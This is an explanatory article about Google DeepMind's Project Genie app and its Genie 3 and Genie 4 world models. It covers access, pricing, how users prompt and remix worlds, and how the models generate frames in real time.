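# Project Genie: Google DeepMind's public prototype for AI-generated interactive worlds

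## What Project Genie is and who can use it

Project Genie is an experimental web app in which people create interactive worlds and move around inside them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, built it on its Genie series of AI models. A user describes a place and a character in words, or supplies a picture, then steers the character with the keyboard while the model generates the scene around it. Users can also rework existing worlds. Each visit lasts about a minute. The app opened to paying subscribers in the United States on January 29, 2026, and since November 18, 2026 it has offered Genie 4, the newest model in the series.

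Genie 3 and Genie 4 are models, and Project Genie is one app for using them. The app also uses Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, which draws a still preview of each world, and Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. A model can have abilities that the app lacks. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), Google's launch announcement, acknowledged that the app left out some abilities the company had shown for Genie 3 the previous August, such as changing a world by text while exploring it.

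### What a world model is

Genie 3 and Genie 4 are world models, which are AI systems that predict how an environment will change, including how it will respond to actions. For example, a world model predicts what a room will look like after a player steps forward, or where a ball will go when the player's foot hits it.

Shlomi Fruchter, who leads Genie's development with Jack Parker-Holder, compares world models to language models in their interview for Google's *Ask a Techspert*. A language model learns a representation of language by predicting the next word, while a world model learns a representation of a world by predicting what happens next in it, given the actions someone takes there. Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with making the term "world model" popular, and says they were the first to train such a model on visual material.

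The first Genie model, from early 2024, learned how interactive environments behave from video alone, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), a short account of the series. Nobody labelled the footage to show which action caused which movement, and no programmer had to write down the law of gravity. A model trained this way learns physical behaviour from footage in which things fall. Journalists often say that world models understand physics, and Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, wrote that they predict how gravity and other physical forces will evolve in an environment. That describes the output fairly but can mislead readers about the method. Google warned at launch that generated worlds would not always follow real-world physics.

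A video generator turns a description into a finished clip, which the user can watch but not change. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) contrasts acting within a world with watching one unfold. A world model cannot prepare a clip in advance because it depends on what the player does. It has to generate each moment from the previous ones and the player's latest action, quickly enough to keep up. Project Genie users can download a recording afterwards, but this is an ordinary video that shows only one of the many routes they could have taken.

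A game engine is the software that runs most video games. It keeps a list of the objects in the world, with each one's position, speed and any other properties the designers chose to record. Many times a second, it applies rules written by programmers, such as how a ball bounces off a wall, and then draws the result. Genie works without that list or those rules. Fruchter describes the model as simulating the whole environment "with no game engine running in the background". This saves a lot of work because nobody has to build the ball or program its bounce before a player can kick it.

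It also removes the guarantee that the world will stay consistent. A conventional game engine stores the fact that a door is locked, but in a generated world the door stays locked only as long as the model keeps predicting a locked door. Google has since used Gemini models to supply reasoning that helps keep the newer model's simulations coherent as they run, according to the model's official page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*.

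A static 3D scene, such as a scan of a museum gallery that people can tour from a laptop, looks closer to Genie because the visitor decides where to go. But the scan is complete before the tour begins, and nothing in it moves. Rivas and colleagues write that, unlike "static 3D snapshots", Genie 3 generates the path ahead as the user moves and simulates physics and interactions. An advantage of the scan is that a visitor who turns round will find the same painting on the same wall. Researchers call this consistency, and it is a hard technical problem for world models.

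### Why an AI laboratory builds one

Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds*, published at the app's launch, recalled that Google DeepMind had presented Genie 3 in the summer of 2025 as a tool for training AI agents, not for entertainment. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or the software that steers a robot across a warehouse. (Fruchter uses the word more loosely, for anyone or anything that acts in a generated world.) Parker-Holder says agents are trained in simulation because letting them learn in the real world would be dangerous and costly.

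Google DeepMind's larger aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. The company made its name partly with agents for single, closed environments such as chess and Go. Rivas and colleagues argue that AGI needs systems that can cope with the diversity of the real world, and they present Genie 3 as a response to that need.

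Project Genie lets subscribers try a research model in a form that Google has adapted for the public. Google calls the app an experimental research prototype and wants to learn from subscribers how people will use world models in AI research and generative media.

### The launch in January 2026

Before January, Google limited access to Genie 3 to trusted testers, outsiders it selects to try a model before a wider release. Google then opened access to subscribers with Project Genie, an app released through Google Labs, its outlet for unfinished experiments. Users had to be at least 18, live in the United States, and subscribe to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive consumer AI plan. A footnote to the announcement excluded the business version of Ultra.

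Ultra cost $250 a month at the time, and Google did not sell Project Genie separately. The subscription also included higher usage limits on Google's other AI products, 30 terabytes of storage and a faster version of Antigravity, a tool for writing software with AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Project Genie virtual world generator* (2026). This makes it hard to say what anyone paid for Genie itself. Subscribers who already had Ultra for programming got Genie at no extra charge, while people who wanted only Genie had to pay for the whole bundle.

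People without a subscription can browse a gallery of worlds that users have made but cannot create their own, according to Google's help page, *Get started with Project Genie*. Subscribers must sign in with a personal Google account. Generating a world does not use AI credits, the tokens that Google sells for extra use of some other products.

Google says on its Labs site that it collects users' interactions with its Labs tools and what the tools produce, removes identifying details with automated software, and has trained reviewers look at the interactions. It keeps these for up to 18 months, separately from the user's account. If users switch off their history, reviewers won't see their future interactions and Google won't use them to improve its models. These terms are ordinary for a Google experiment, but they matter more for Project Genie because it invites people to upload pictures.

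### Wider access from May

On May 19, 2026, Google announced that it would gradually open the app to adult Ultra subscribers around the world (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). It also introduced a way to start a world from a real place in the United States, using street-level photographs from Google Maps.

On the same day, Google (2026) added a smaller Ultra plan at $100 a month and cut the existing one from $250 to $200. Project Genie came only with the $200 plan, so the price of access fell by a fifth. Engadget's *The Google AI Ultra plan now starts at $100 a month* (2026) could easily confuse buyers because it described the cost of the top tier as halved, from $250 to $100, though it also pointed out that Project Genie required the $200 plan.

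Google did not always make clear which Ultra plan the app required. On its plans page in September 2026, Google listed Project Genie among the benefits of Ultra, "starting at" $99.99 a month. It noted that the app required an Ultra plan but didn't specify which one. On a separate help page, Google restricts the app to the "20x" plan, which is named for its usage limits and costs $199.99 a month. In November, Google again offered access to "eligible" Ultra subscribers, the word it had used in May for people on the $200 plan.

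"Globally" also needs a qualification. According to the app's help page, Project Genie is available wherever Google sells Ultra, which the September plans page put at more than 150 countries. The same plans page put Project Genie itself in more than 140. But the Labs site's list of launched countries that month had only about 110 countries and territories. It included the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil, but not India or any member state of the European Union, although the site itself worked in French, German, Italian and Polish. One of these pages may have been out of date, but anyone in India or the EU had good reason to check availability before subscribing.

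### Genie 4 and the opening to developers

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, its first real-time world model to generate sound along with the picture, on October 27, 2026. At first only trusted testers could use it, as Gangwar reported the next day. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced on November 18 that eligible Ultra subscribers could use the model in Project Genie. This was about three weeks after the preview, whereas subscribers had waited more than five months after the preview of Genie 3.

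The November update added features as well as a new model, according to *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement by the Japanese news site らぼまる. Users of Genie 4 can now alter a world with text while inside it, which the app did not allow at launch. Genie 3 remains available, with upgrades. Google also added a community gallery and the "Project Genie agent", an assistant that helps users work out what they want to build.

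Subscribers to Google AI Pro, which cost $19.99 a month in September, can now join a waitlist for Project Genie. If Google admits them on their current terms, the minimum price of access will fall from $200 a month to about a tenth of that. The waitlist does not set a date for access, however, and in early December 2026 Google DeepMind still described the model's arrival in the app as "starting with" eligible Ultra subscribers.

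The day after the app's update, Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) invited developers to build interactive worlds with the model through the Gemini API, which lets outside software use Google's AI models. SiliconANGLE had thought in January that such a move was possible. Developers can also use Genie 4 through Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. Until November 19, subscribers used the public version of Genie on Google's own site, under the app's rules. Other companies can now build the model into their own products, which changes who can enter a generated world.

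Google took a world model from selected testers to paying subscribers and outside developers in under a year, and people disagree about the release's significance. Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", its central goal. Others see a threat to video game companies, which spend years and large budgets building interactive worlds by hand. Critics of the release question, among other things, whether Google can keep copyrighted characters out of the worlds users make.

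## How a user sketches, explores and remixes a world

Google divides Project Genie into three modes. In world sketching, the user sets up a place and a character and sees a still preview. In world exploration, the user spends about a minute inside the world. In world remixing, the user makes a new world from the prompts of an existing one. One of Google's launch examples, a shiba inu dog in an alpine meadow, is simple enough to illustrate all three.

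### Describing the meadow

At launch, the user began with two text boxes. The first, headed "What does your world look like?", was for the environment. The second was for the character, which could be a person, an animal, an object or something else, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out 'Project Genie' to generate playable worlds*. In one example, Google described the environment as a photorealistic meadow of wildflowers, with a log cabin among evergreens, a split-rail fence and three snowy peaks in the background. It described the character as a shiba inu "centered in the frame", seen from the angle of a third-person video game, "with highly responsive controls".

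The phrase "highly responsive" will look odd to game developers, who can measure how quickly a character responds in a game engine and adjust the code. Project Genie users can only request responsiveness, and Google warned at launch that characters might respond slowly anyway.

"Character" means whatever the user steers. Google's examples include a vintage roadster, a cardboard box with two fat legs, and the nose of a white surfboard. The surfboard prompt describes only the part of the board a surfer would see, which puts the user on top of it.

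The user also chooses between a first-person view, through the character's eyes, and a third-person view, which shows the character on screen. At launch, Engadget listed a third option, isometric (a fixed diagonal view from above, common in strategy games), but by October Google's help page listed only the first two. The user can also say how the character gets around, for example by walking, riding, flying or driving.

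Pressing "Create Sketch" then produced the preview, according to T3's *Now Gemini AI lets you play God*. Nano Banana Pro drew a still picture of the dog in its meadow, which the user could edit before going in. Google's help page lists adding, changing and removing things as possible edits. A user might remove the fence or put smoke above the cabin's chimney. Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to write prompts, changed the weather several times after sketching a world and ended up with a flight around Chicago in a blizzard. *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* reported that most edits worked, but that asking for green hair sometimes produced purple hair.

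In January, Genie 3 used the finished picture as the starting point for the world. Users could move around inside the world but could not ask for changes, so they had to edit the picture before entering if they wanted, for example, a different cabin.

It also helps to have a prompt ready, because users have to queue at busy times and Google gives them 30 seconds to create a world when their turn comes.

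### Weak and strong prompts

If a user types only "a forest" and "a dog", the app can make a world from that, but the models have to choose almost everything in it. In the Google post *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, McHugh-Johnson (2026) advises users to make more of those choices themselves. They can specify whether the forest is lush or wintry, which buildings or objects are in it, what the weather is like, and whether it should look like a photograph, a cartoon or a video game.

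Google's meadow prompt covers most of these questions. It sets the visual style and gives the dog a cabin and a fence to walk towards, with mountains in the distance. But it leaves out the weather and doesn't describe how the dog moves, which McHugh-Johnson suggests adding. She also suggests having the character affect its surroundings, such as by leaving a puff of smoke after every hop. A stronger prompt might add: "It bounds through the grass. Petals scatter where it lands."

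McHugh-Johnson also recommends short, declarative statements. A user can reconcile this with her advice to be detailed by writing several short sentences that each specify something visible. One of her own examples, an underwater scene with lots of coral and a goldfish for a character, leaves nearly as much open as "a forest" does.

Genie has no programmed rules for collisions or friction, so Google's prompt for the cardboard box has to describe how a solid box would look and behave. The box stands on a workbench among a toy car, an ice cream cone and some alphabet blocks. The prompt specifies that these objects are separate from the player's character, that the box presses into the wood "without sliding", and that it casts a sharp shadow to ground it visually. Someone seems to have written the prompt after seeing earlier boxes slide across the table or merge with the blocks.

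The current guide, Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie*, covers Genie 4 and again recommends simple, direct language. It tells users to put the viewpoint in the prompt itself and to describe mood with sensory details. Because Genie 4 generates sound, a phrase like "rain on cobblestones" now affects the sound as well as the image.

Google DeepMind does not always follow this advice. One example prompt on its Genie 4 page uses about two hundred words to describe a river with two axolotls (a kind of salamander). It specifies exactly two and ends with an instruction not to "mix animal species or add legs!" Another example uses only a dozen words to describe the Royal Opera House just after a show, with an audience member as the character. Google chose the recordings for this showcase, so they don't reveal how often either style of prompt fails.

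In March, McHugh-Johnson directed users who struggle with prompts to the Gemini app, a separate Google product, to have their descriptions rewritten. The November update added an assistant to Project Genie itself. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) describes this "Project Genie agent" as a conversational creation agent, so a user can develop a world through conversation instead of having to write a complete prompt at the first attempt. The agent is part of the app rather than either Genie model, and it is different from the agents that researchers hope to train inside generated worlds.

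### Starting from a photograph or a real place

The user can upload a picture instead of relying on text alone. A photograph of a dog in a field would work if the dog is near the centre and enough of the field is visible to define the environment. For third-person scenes in Genie 4, Google DeepMind also recommends leaving the subject room to move.

If the character in an uploaded picture doesn't respond to the controls, Google suggests placing it more prominently in the view. If this happens in a realistic scene, Google suggests making the scene look more like a game. The app also has precautions for minors and uploaded photographs of people, and it may refuse some requests.

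In May 2026, Google added real places as starting points. The user taps a map pin, picks a location in the United States and can add a style such as "Desert Sands" or "Stone Age". The user then chooses a character, for which Rivas and colleagues suggested options such as a favourite animal, a comic book hero or a claymation monster. The app then uses images from Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs, to create the opening scene. Outside developers can also use the underlying technology, Maps Imagery Grounding.

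In one example from Rivas and colleagues, the "Ocean World" style lets a user scuba dive around the Golden Gate Bridge among schools of fish. In another, the "B&W film" style turns the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas into a 1920s scene with saloons, vintage cars and trading posts.

Google ties only the "starting location" of these worlds to Street View, so the model probably invents at least some of what a user finds beyond the Stockyards. The 1920s version is an even less reliable guide to the real place, because Street View's photographs are modern and the model has to make up the saloons. The result is a guess at the period rather than a historical reconstruction. Google DeepMind warns that even Genie 4 cannot simulate real locations with perfect accuracy.

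Google said in May that it planned to add more countries, but its help page in October still limited the feature to US locations. Subscribers abroad could use the feature, but only with those locations. The locations also had to comply with Google's policy on Street View imagery.

The November update gave Genie 3 another kind of starting point, which AlternativeTo calls "panorama grounding". As the name suggests, the user bases a world on a panoramic image. An ordinary photograph of the meadow shows what is in front of the camera, and the model has to invent the rest. A full panorama would also show what is behind the camera, so the model would have less to invent when the dog turns round.

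### Which model does what

When the user is happy with the sketch, they press "Create World" and wait a few seconds. Nano Banana Pro, which drew the still picture and made any edits, is no longer used after this point, and Genie 3 generates everything that moves.

Rivas and colleagues name Gemini as one of three models behind the app, but they explain only what the other two do. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* places Gemini in world sketching, alongside Nano Banana Pro. Gemini most likely helped turn the user's words into instructions for the picture.

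TechSpot, a technology news site, credited Gemini and Nano Banana Pro with supporting the worlds' spatial consistency and textures. Nano Banana Pro does influence textures, since it draws the picture the world starts from. But Google, the better source on its own system, attributed the consistency to Genie 3.

Google says Genie 4 uses Gemini Omni, which it also offers as a video generator, to base the simulation on how real things look and behave. Other Gemini models interpret the user's prompts and plan events as the world changes. In one Google DeepMind example, prompted by a single sentence, a robot arm releases liquid from a pipette into a lab plate, which sets off tiny electric sparks. These events have to happen in the right order, which is the kind of planning Google assigns to Gemini.

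### Walking through the meadow

The user moves the dog forward, left, back and right with the W, A, S and D keys, as is common in PC games. The arrow keys turn the camera. The space bar makes the character jump or rise, depending on whether it is, say, a dog or a parrot. These were the only controls at launch, according to HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here*. A bar at the top of the screen shows how much time is left.

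The sketch shows the cabin from one side. If the user walks the dog round to the back, Genie 3 has to generate a rear wall, and whatever lies beyond it, as the dog gets there. One world in Google's gallery highlights this process. The user wanders out of a library and through the rooms of a manor house that keeps expanding as they explore.

Project Genie supplies scenery and movement, but Engadget pointed out that it has no traditional game mechanics, such as a score or a way of winning. In one gallery world, the user can glide down from a mountaintop and aim for a series of rings, but the app doesn't count how many they fly through.

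Sometimes the controls fail. A character may run backwards, for example, and Google recommends pressing the space bar to reset it.

### Changing the meadow from inside

The January app doesn't let users change a world by typing while they explore it, a feature Google calls "promptable world events". When Google previewed Genie 3, Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reported that the feature was new to the series. With it, a user in the meadow could have asked for a snowstorm, or for a second dog to come out of the cabin.

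Promptable events have uses beyond entertainment. According to a description of a talk on Genie 3 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they let users model counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a researcher could run a street scene once as it is and once with a child stepping into the road. Subscribers in January could only approximate this by making two separate worlds, which might have differed in other ways too.

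Live changes reached the app in November 2026, letting Genie 4 users alter the weather, add characters, move the camera, and direct what a character does or says. Genie 3 also gained what AlternativeTo calls "real-time events", which are probably the promptable events that Google had held back. If so, subscribers got them about fifteen months after the preview.

Prompting a running world differs from sketching one. Google DeepMind advises asking for one clear action or change at a time. For example, a user could enter "Snow begins to fall" and then "A deer steps out of the trees", rather than ask for a night-time blizzard, a deer and a fire in the cabin all at once. Google DeepMind also warns that details can drift after several complex edits, which is a reason to limit the number of changes.

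Genie 4 often produces legible writing only when the words appear in the original description, so a user who wants a name over the cabin door should include it there before entering the world.

Google added sound at the same time, but only with Genie 4. In the announcement, which らぼまる quotes, Google promised audio that adapts as the scene unfolds, so the dog's paws might crunch once the snow has settled. The model can also generate dialogue, and Google DeepMind says characters can speak directly with the user.

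Subscribers who choose Genie 4 miss some features, however. AlternativeTo lists panorama grounding, three-minute sessions and "world chaining", which presumably links one generated world to another, as upgrades to Genie 3. A user who wants a talking deer therefore needs Genie 4, but Genie 3 may be better for a longer walk.

### Remixing the meadow and taking it away

When the time runs out, the user can return to the meadow with a "revisit" option, which generates the world again from the same prompts. Google warns that the results can differ. The fence may be somewhere else, and any tracks the dog left in the grass will probably be gone. A saved file in a conventional game can record where the player left everything, but here the user keeps only the prompts.

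Because the world comes from text, a user can remix it by editing the description, for example by keeping the meadow and replacing the shiba inu with a snowmobile, or by keeping the dog and moving it to the moon. Learn Prompting recommends keeping the parts that work and changing the character, the environment or the background. Users can also remix other people's worlds and Google's templates. A remix reuses the description of a world, so the new version may differ even in places the user didn't mean to change.

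The gallery is the main place to find worlds to remix. At launch, Google filled it with a curated selection, including a cat riding a robot vacuum cleaner around a living room and a snail on a felt racetrack. Some of these worlds also test the model. In one, a blue orb leaves a trail of paint across a blank space, which Google says tests Genie's memory of the visitor's actions. In another, Google invites visitors to check their own footprints on a snowy mountain path.

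The app's community gallery, added in November, lets users find worlds that other people have made, which gives them more prompts to build on than Google's own selection could. For users who don't know where to begin, the app has had a randomizer since launch. By October, it was a "Roll the dice" button that produced a surprise world.

The downloadable video preserves one version of the meadow, even if the app never generates that version again. Both the picture and the sound in videos made with Genie 4 carry SynthID, an invisible watermark Google uses to identify AI-generated material.

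## How Genie generates a world frame by frame

Genie 3 generates all the movement in the meadow by predicting the next picture, 24 times a second, from the pictures so far and the keys the user has pressed. The most detailed public description of this process is a 2024 paper on the first Genie model, a research system that made small two-dimensional platform games.

Google does not appear to have published an equivalent paper on Genie 3 or Genie 4. It outlined Genie 2's design in a few paragraphs and a diagram. Its Genie 3 announcement and Genie 4 web page mostly describe what the models can do, and omit their parameter counts and training data. Two days after the Genie 4 preview, *拉爆游戏引擎？*, an analysis on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, noted that Google DeepMind had not disclosed the model's full network structure. Any account of how the current models work internally therefore relies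 partly on inference from the older ones.

### The core prediction

The Genie models are autoregressive, which means that each frame they produce becomes part of the material for the next one. In the notation of probability, the core prediction is:

*p*(next frame | past frames, past actions)

The *p* stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The expression describes how likely each possible next frame is, given the past frames and the user's past actions. The past frames show where the dog is and what the cabin looks like. Together they also show how fast the dog is moving, which a single frame can't. The past actions include the key the user has just pressed, so they determine which way the dog should go next. Without the actions, the expression would describe a model that continues a video plausibly, regardless of what the user does.

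The model works with probabilities because the past rarely determines what comes next. When the dog rounds the cabin, the rear wall could have a door, a window or a stack of firewood. The model picks one of these and adds it to the past frames, so if it picked a door, later predictions should include that door. A second visit from the same prompts starts without that history, so the wall may have a window instead.

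In a May 2026 interview with heise online, *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Jack Parker-Holder described Genie as "more of a language model than a classic video model" because it adds one frame at a time, as a language model adds words.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) writes the first Genie's prediction more compactly, as *z*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is a compressed version of the current scene, *a*ₜ is the action, and *F* is the model that turns them into the next scene. The equation includes only the current scene, but the first Genie used up to 16 frames, and Genie 3 can draw on far more.

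### The first Genie

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained their model on videos of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a scene. They searched public internet videos for suitable titles and for words such as "speedrun", which gave them 55 million 16-second clips, or about 244,000 hours. Many of the clips were poor, showing menu screens or streamers' faces. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos by hand, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to cut the collection to 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours. In a test, a smaller model produced better video when trained on the filtered clips than on the full collection.

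Earlier world models typically needed a record of the actions taken, which is costly to collect and rarely comes with internet video. Bruce and colleagues avoided this requirement with a three-part design.

**The video tokenizer** compresses each frame into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of 1,024 codes. The training frames were only 160 by 90 pixels, and the tokenizer divided them into squares four pixels wide, roughly 900 per frame. Predicting a frame then means choosing about 900 codes, much as a language model chooses words from its vocabulary. A decoder turns the codes back into a picture.

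**The latent action model** infers the actions that serve as controls, which are called "latent" because nobody recorded them. During training, one half of the model receives the frames up to a certain moment and the next frame, and encodes the change as one of eight codes. The other half is trained to reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and the code.

Eight codes are far too few to describe a picture, so a useful code has to convey whatever the earlier frames leave most uncertain. In a platform game, that is usually what the player did. Suppose a character is standing at the edge of a platform. In the next frame, it could be in the air or walking back. The earlier frames already show the platform, the sky and the character's clothes, so the code only needs to indicate whether the character jumped or turned back.

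The eight codes had no names, so a new player had to try each one to find out what it did, which Bruce and colleagues compared to learning the buttons on a new controller. The codes kept their meanings from one scene to another, and some of them corresponded to moving left, moving right, jumping and doing nothing. The researchers found that more codes improved the model but made it harder to play. After training, they kept only the latent action model's list of codes, and the player's choices replaced the inferred actions.

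**The dynamics model** predicts each new frame. It has 10.1 billion of the system's 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To train it, the researchers hid between half and all of the tokens in a stretch of video and had it fill them in, given the actions. During play, it fills in each new frame over 25 rounds.

Bruce and colleagues also measured how much the actions affected the generated frames. They generated frames once with the actions inferred from a real clip and once with random actions, then compared both versions with the clip. A bigger difference in how well they matched it meant that the actions had more effect. A latent action model that worked from the original pixels scored 1.91, while one that worked from the tokens scored 1.33, apparently because compressing the frames had removed some of the information about movement.

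Much of the engineering went into limiting computation. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and a standard transformer compares every token with every other token. Sixteen frames of 900 tokens each would require about 207 million comparisons in each layer. Genie instead alternates between comparing tokens within a frame and comparing tokens in the same position across frames, which reduces the number to about 13 million.

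The method also worked outside games. The researchers trained a smaller version on videos of robot arms, without the recorded actions, and it learned consistent codes for moving the arm up, down and left. It also learned how a bag of crisps changes shape when the arm squeezes it.

The first Genie was barely playable. It generated about one frame per second, and its memory held 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of footage. If a character ran to the right for two seconds and then turned back, the model had to make up the landscape again.

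### Genie 2

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball et al., 2024) moved from flat platform games to three-dimensional scenes. The model still compressed the frames and used a large transformer to predict the next one from earlier frames and actions. However, it generated each frame by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left.

Players controlled Genie 2 with an ordinary keyboard and mouse instead of eight unnamed codes. The model had to identify which part of the picture a key should affect. In one example, the arrow keys should move a robot and not the trees or clouds. To strengthen the controls, Google DeepMind used classifier-free guidance, which generally works by comparing a prediction that takes the action into account with one that ignores it, and exaggerating the difference. The company did not explain in its announcement how it matched keys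 to movements in its training videos, so it is unclear whether Genie 2 still relied on inferred actions.

Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. These examples came from the full model and were meant to show what was possible. Real-time play required a distilled version (a faster model trained to imitate the slower one), which had lower picture quality. In one of the published failures, a ghost appears in a garden while the player is doing nothing. A game engine would show a ghost only if somebody had put one in the game, but Genie 2 could produce one because it generates each new frame as a possible continuation of the earlier ones.

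### Twenty-four frames a second

Genie 3 was Google DeepMind's first world model to allow real-time interaction, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025). Engadget reported that it generates 24 frames per second at 720p, up from 360p for Genie 2.

At 24 frames per second, Genie 3 has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. The first Genie took about a second to generate a frame of 14,400 pixels. Genie 3 generates 720p frames, which normally have 921,600 pixels, 64 times as many. At its frame rate, that is about 1,500 times as many pixels per second. If Genie 3 filled in each frame over 25 rounds, as the first model did, each round would have to take less than two milliseconds. Google hasn't said how it made the model so much faster. Distillation is an obvious candidate because it was used in Genie 2, but that is a guess.

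Adding more chips can speed up a single frame, but the model still has to generate the frames one after another. Frame 501 depends on frame 500 and on a key the user may not have pressed yet, so the model can't prepare it in advance. A video generator doesn't have to make its frames in order or respond to key presses, and its users expect to wait.

At 24 frames per second, a minute contains 1,440 frames, each built on earlier ones, and the history grows as the session continues. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give the example of a user who returns to a place after a minute. The model has to find the relevant information from a minute ago, and it has to do this kind of search several times per second as new input arrives. Genie 3's visual memory extends back about a minute. At the full frame rate, that is 90 times as many frames as the first Genie could use. Google has not disclosed whether the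 model keeps all of them or a compressed summary. The computing needed to generate frames this way is one reason Project Genie sessions are short.

### The path of a key press

Genie generates frames on a cluster of TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI, rather than on the user's computer. Parker-Holder told heise online that a button press goes over the network to the cluster, which sends back a finished frame.

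Suppose the user presses W to move the dog forward. The browser sends the key press to Google. By the time it arrives, the model may already be generating a frame that doesn't take it into account, in which case the key press first affects the next frame. The model then generates that frame, with the dog starting to move, and the cluster sends it back for the browser to display.

The delay between a key press and the visible response is called latency, and it is separate from the frame rate. For example, if the network took 30 milliseconds in each direction and the model used its full 42 milliseconds, a key press that arrived just as a new frame began would produce a visible response in 30 + 42 + 30 = 102 milliseconds. A press that arrived just too late would wait up to 42 milliseconds more, for a total of about 144. The picture would lag two to four frames behind the player's input even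 while running at 24 frames per second. Google has not published a breakdown like this, and a real one would also include the time needed to compress and display the picture. A faster model would shorten only part of the delay, because a user far from the cluster would still wait for the network.

### How small errors add up

Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that generating an environment autoregressively is generally harder than generating an entire video, because "inaccuracies tend to accumulate over time". A system that works on a whole clip together can adjust the beginning to fit the end, but Genie has to continue from frames the user has already seen, including any mistakes in them.

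Small errors can quickly become noticeable if they keep going in the same direction. Hypothetically, if a cabin drifted left by a tenth of a pixel per frame, nobody would notice the change between frames, but after a minute it would have moved 144 pixels, about a ninth of the screen's width. If the errors went randomly left and right, most of them would cancel out, and the cabin would typically end up only about four pixels from where it started.

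Other errors happen in a single frame. If the model had a one in 1,000 chance at each frame of dropping the fence from the meadow and never restoring it, the fence would last the full minute in only about 24% of visits. Cutting the risk to one in 10,000 would raise this to about 87%.

A real model may correct a small mistake because the corrected picture looks more natural, or it may make the mistake worse. The first Genie's training suggests one way a mistake could get worse. Bruce and colleagues gave the model tokens from real footage and compared its predictions with the real next frames, but in play the model has to continue from its own output. A generated frame that looks slightly wrong resembles the training footage less, so the next prediction may be worse.

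### Consistency without stored objects

When the dog turns back towards the cabin, Genie 3 can generate the view only from what it retains from earlier frames, the description and the user's actions. It has no list of objects or explicit 3D model.

Willison (2024) described a failure in Oasis, an AI-generated imitation of the game Minecraft by the companies Decart and Etched. Oasis generated each frame from the previous one. If the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the old surroundings vanished and Oasis created a new world, probably because a frame of plain blue sky contains almost no information about where the player was standing. A model that relies on that frame has to invent the landscape when the player looks down again.

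A longer memory fixes part of this problem. The Decoder reported that Genie 3 uses up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each frame. In one of Google's recordings, trees beside an ancient Greek building go out of view and look the same when they return.

The memory makes the earlier trees available, but the model still has to learn to use them. When the camera returns to the same place at a different angle, the model has to recognise the place and draw the same trees from the new angle. It can learn this from real footage, where buildings and trees normally stay put while the camera turns away and back. During training, a model that redraws the same tree will usually predict the footage better than one that draws a new tree. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency "an emergent capability", meaning that it arose from training without a component built for that purpose.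 Google hasn't published the architecture, so outsiders can't check how much the design helped.

According to the announcement, Genie 3's memory goes back one minute, but its worlds stay largely consistent for several. Both can be true because the model has a recent picture of the cabin to work from as long as the cabin stays on screen or comes back into view every so often. If the cabin has been out of sight for two minutes, it is no longer in the model's memory, and the model may have to generate it again from the description.

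Parker-Holder and Fruchter contrast Genie 3 with two methods that store a scene. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network trained on photographs of a particular scene to give the colour and density of each point in it. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a large collection of soft, coloured blobs. Both have the same built-in consistency as the museum scan. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a page about Genie 3, describes Genie's environments as "far more dynamic and detailed" than these methods allow. The claim about movement is easy to believe, because Genie can generate a dog running through grass that no camera ever recorded. The claim about detail depends on what the user wants, because a good scan of a real room contains details that Genie could only guess.

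### What Gemini adds to Genie 4

Google has said more about the models around Genie 4 than about Genie 4 itself. For example, Google DeepMind does not explain whether Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni by starting as a copy of it, learning from its output, or using it in some other way. Its page on Genie 4 also gives no frame rate or resolution, so the figure of 42 milliseconds per frame may not apply to that model.

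A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, handles complicated events. Gangwar reported that it breaks a prompt into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and makes sure the steps happen as planned. If the user asks for something unexpected, it changes the plan. In the meadow, a request for a deer to knock over the fence might become three steps: the deer comes out of the trees, runs at the fence and hits it. Gemini could then delay the last step until the deer reached the fence.

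In a robotics experiment, Google DeepMind used a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, to plan a task and send the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation ran. Genie 4 then predicted each frame from the text so far as well as past frames and actions, written as *p*(next frame | past frames, past actions, text so far). Genie 3 could already respond to text in a running world, but in this experiment another AI system wrote the text and could base each caption on what had just happened.

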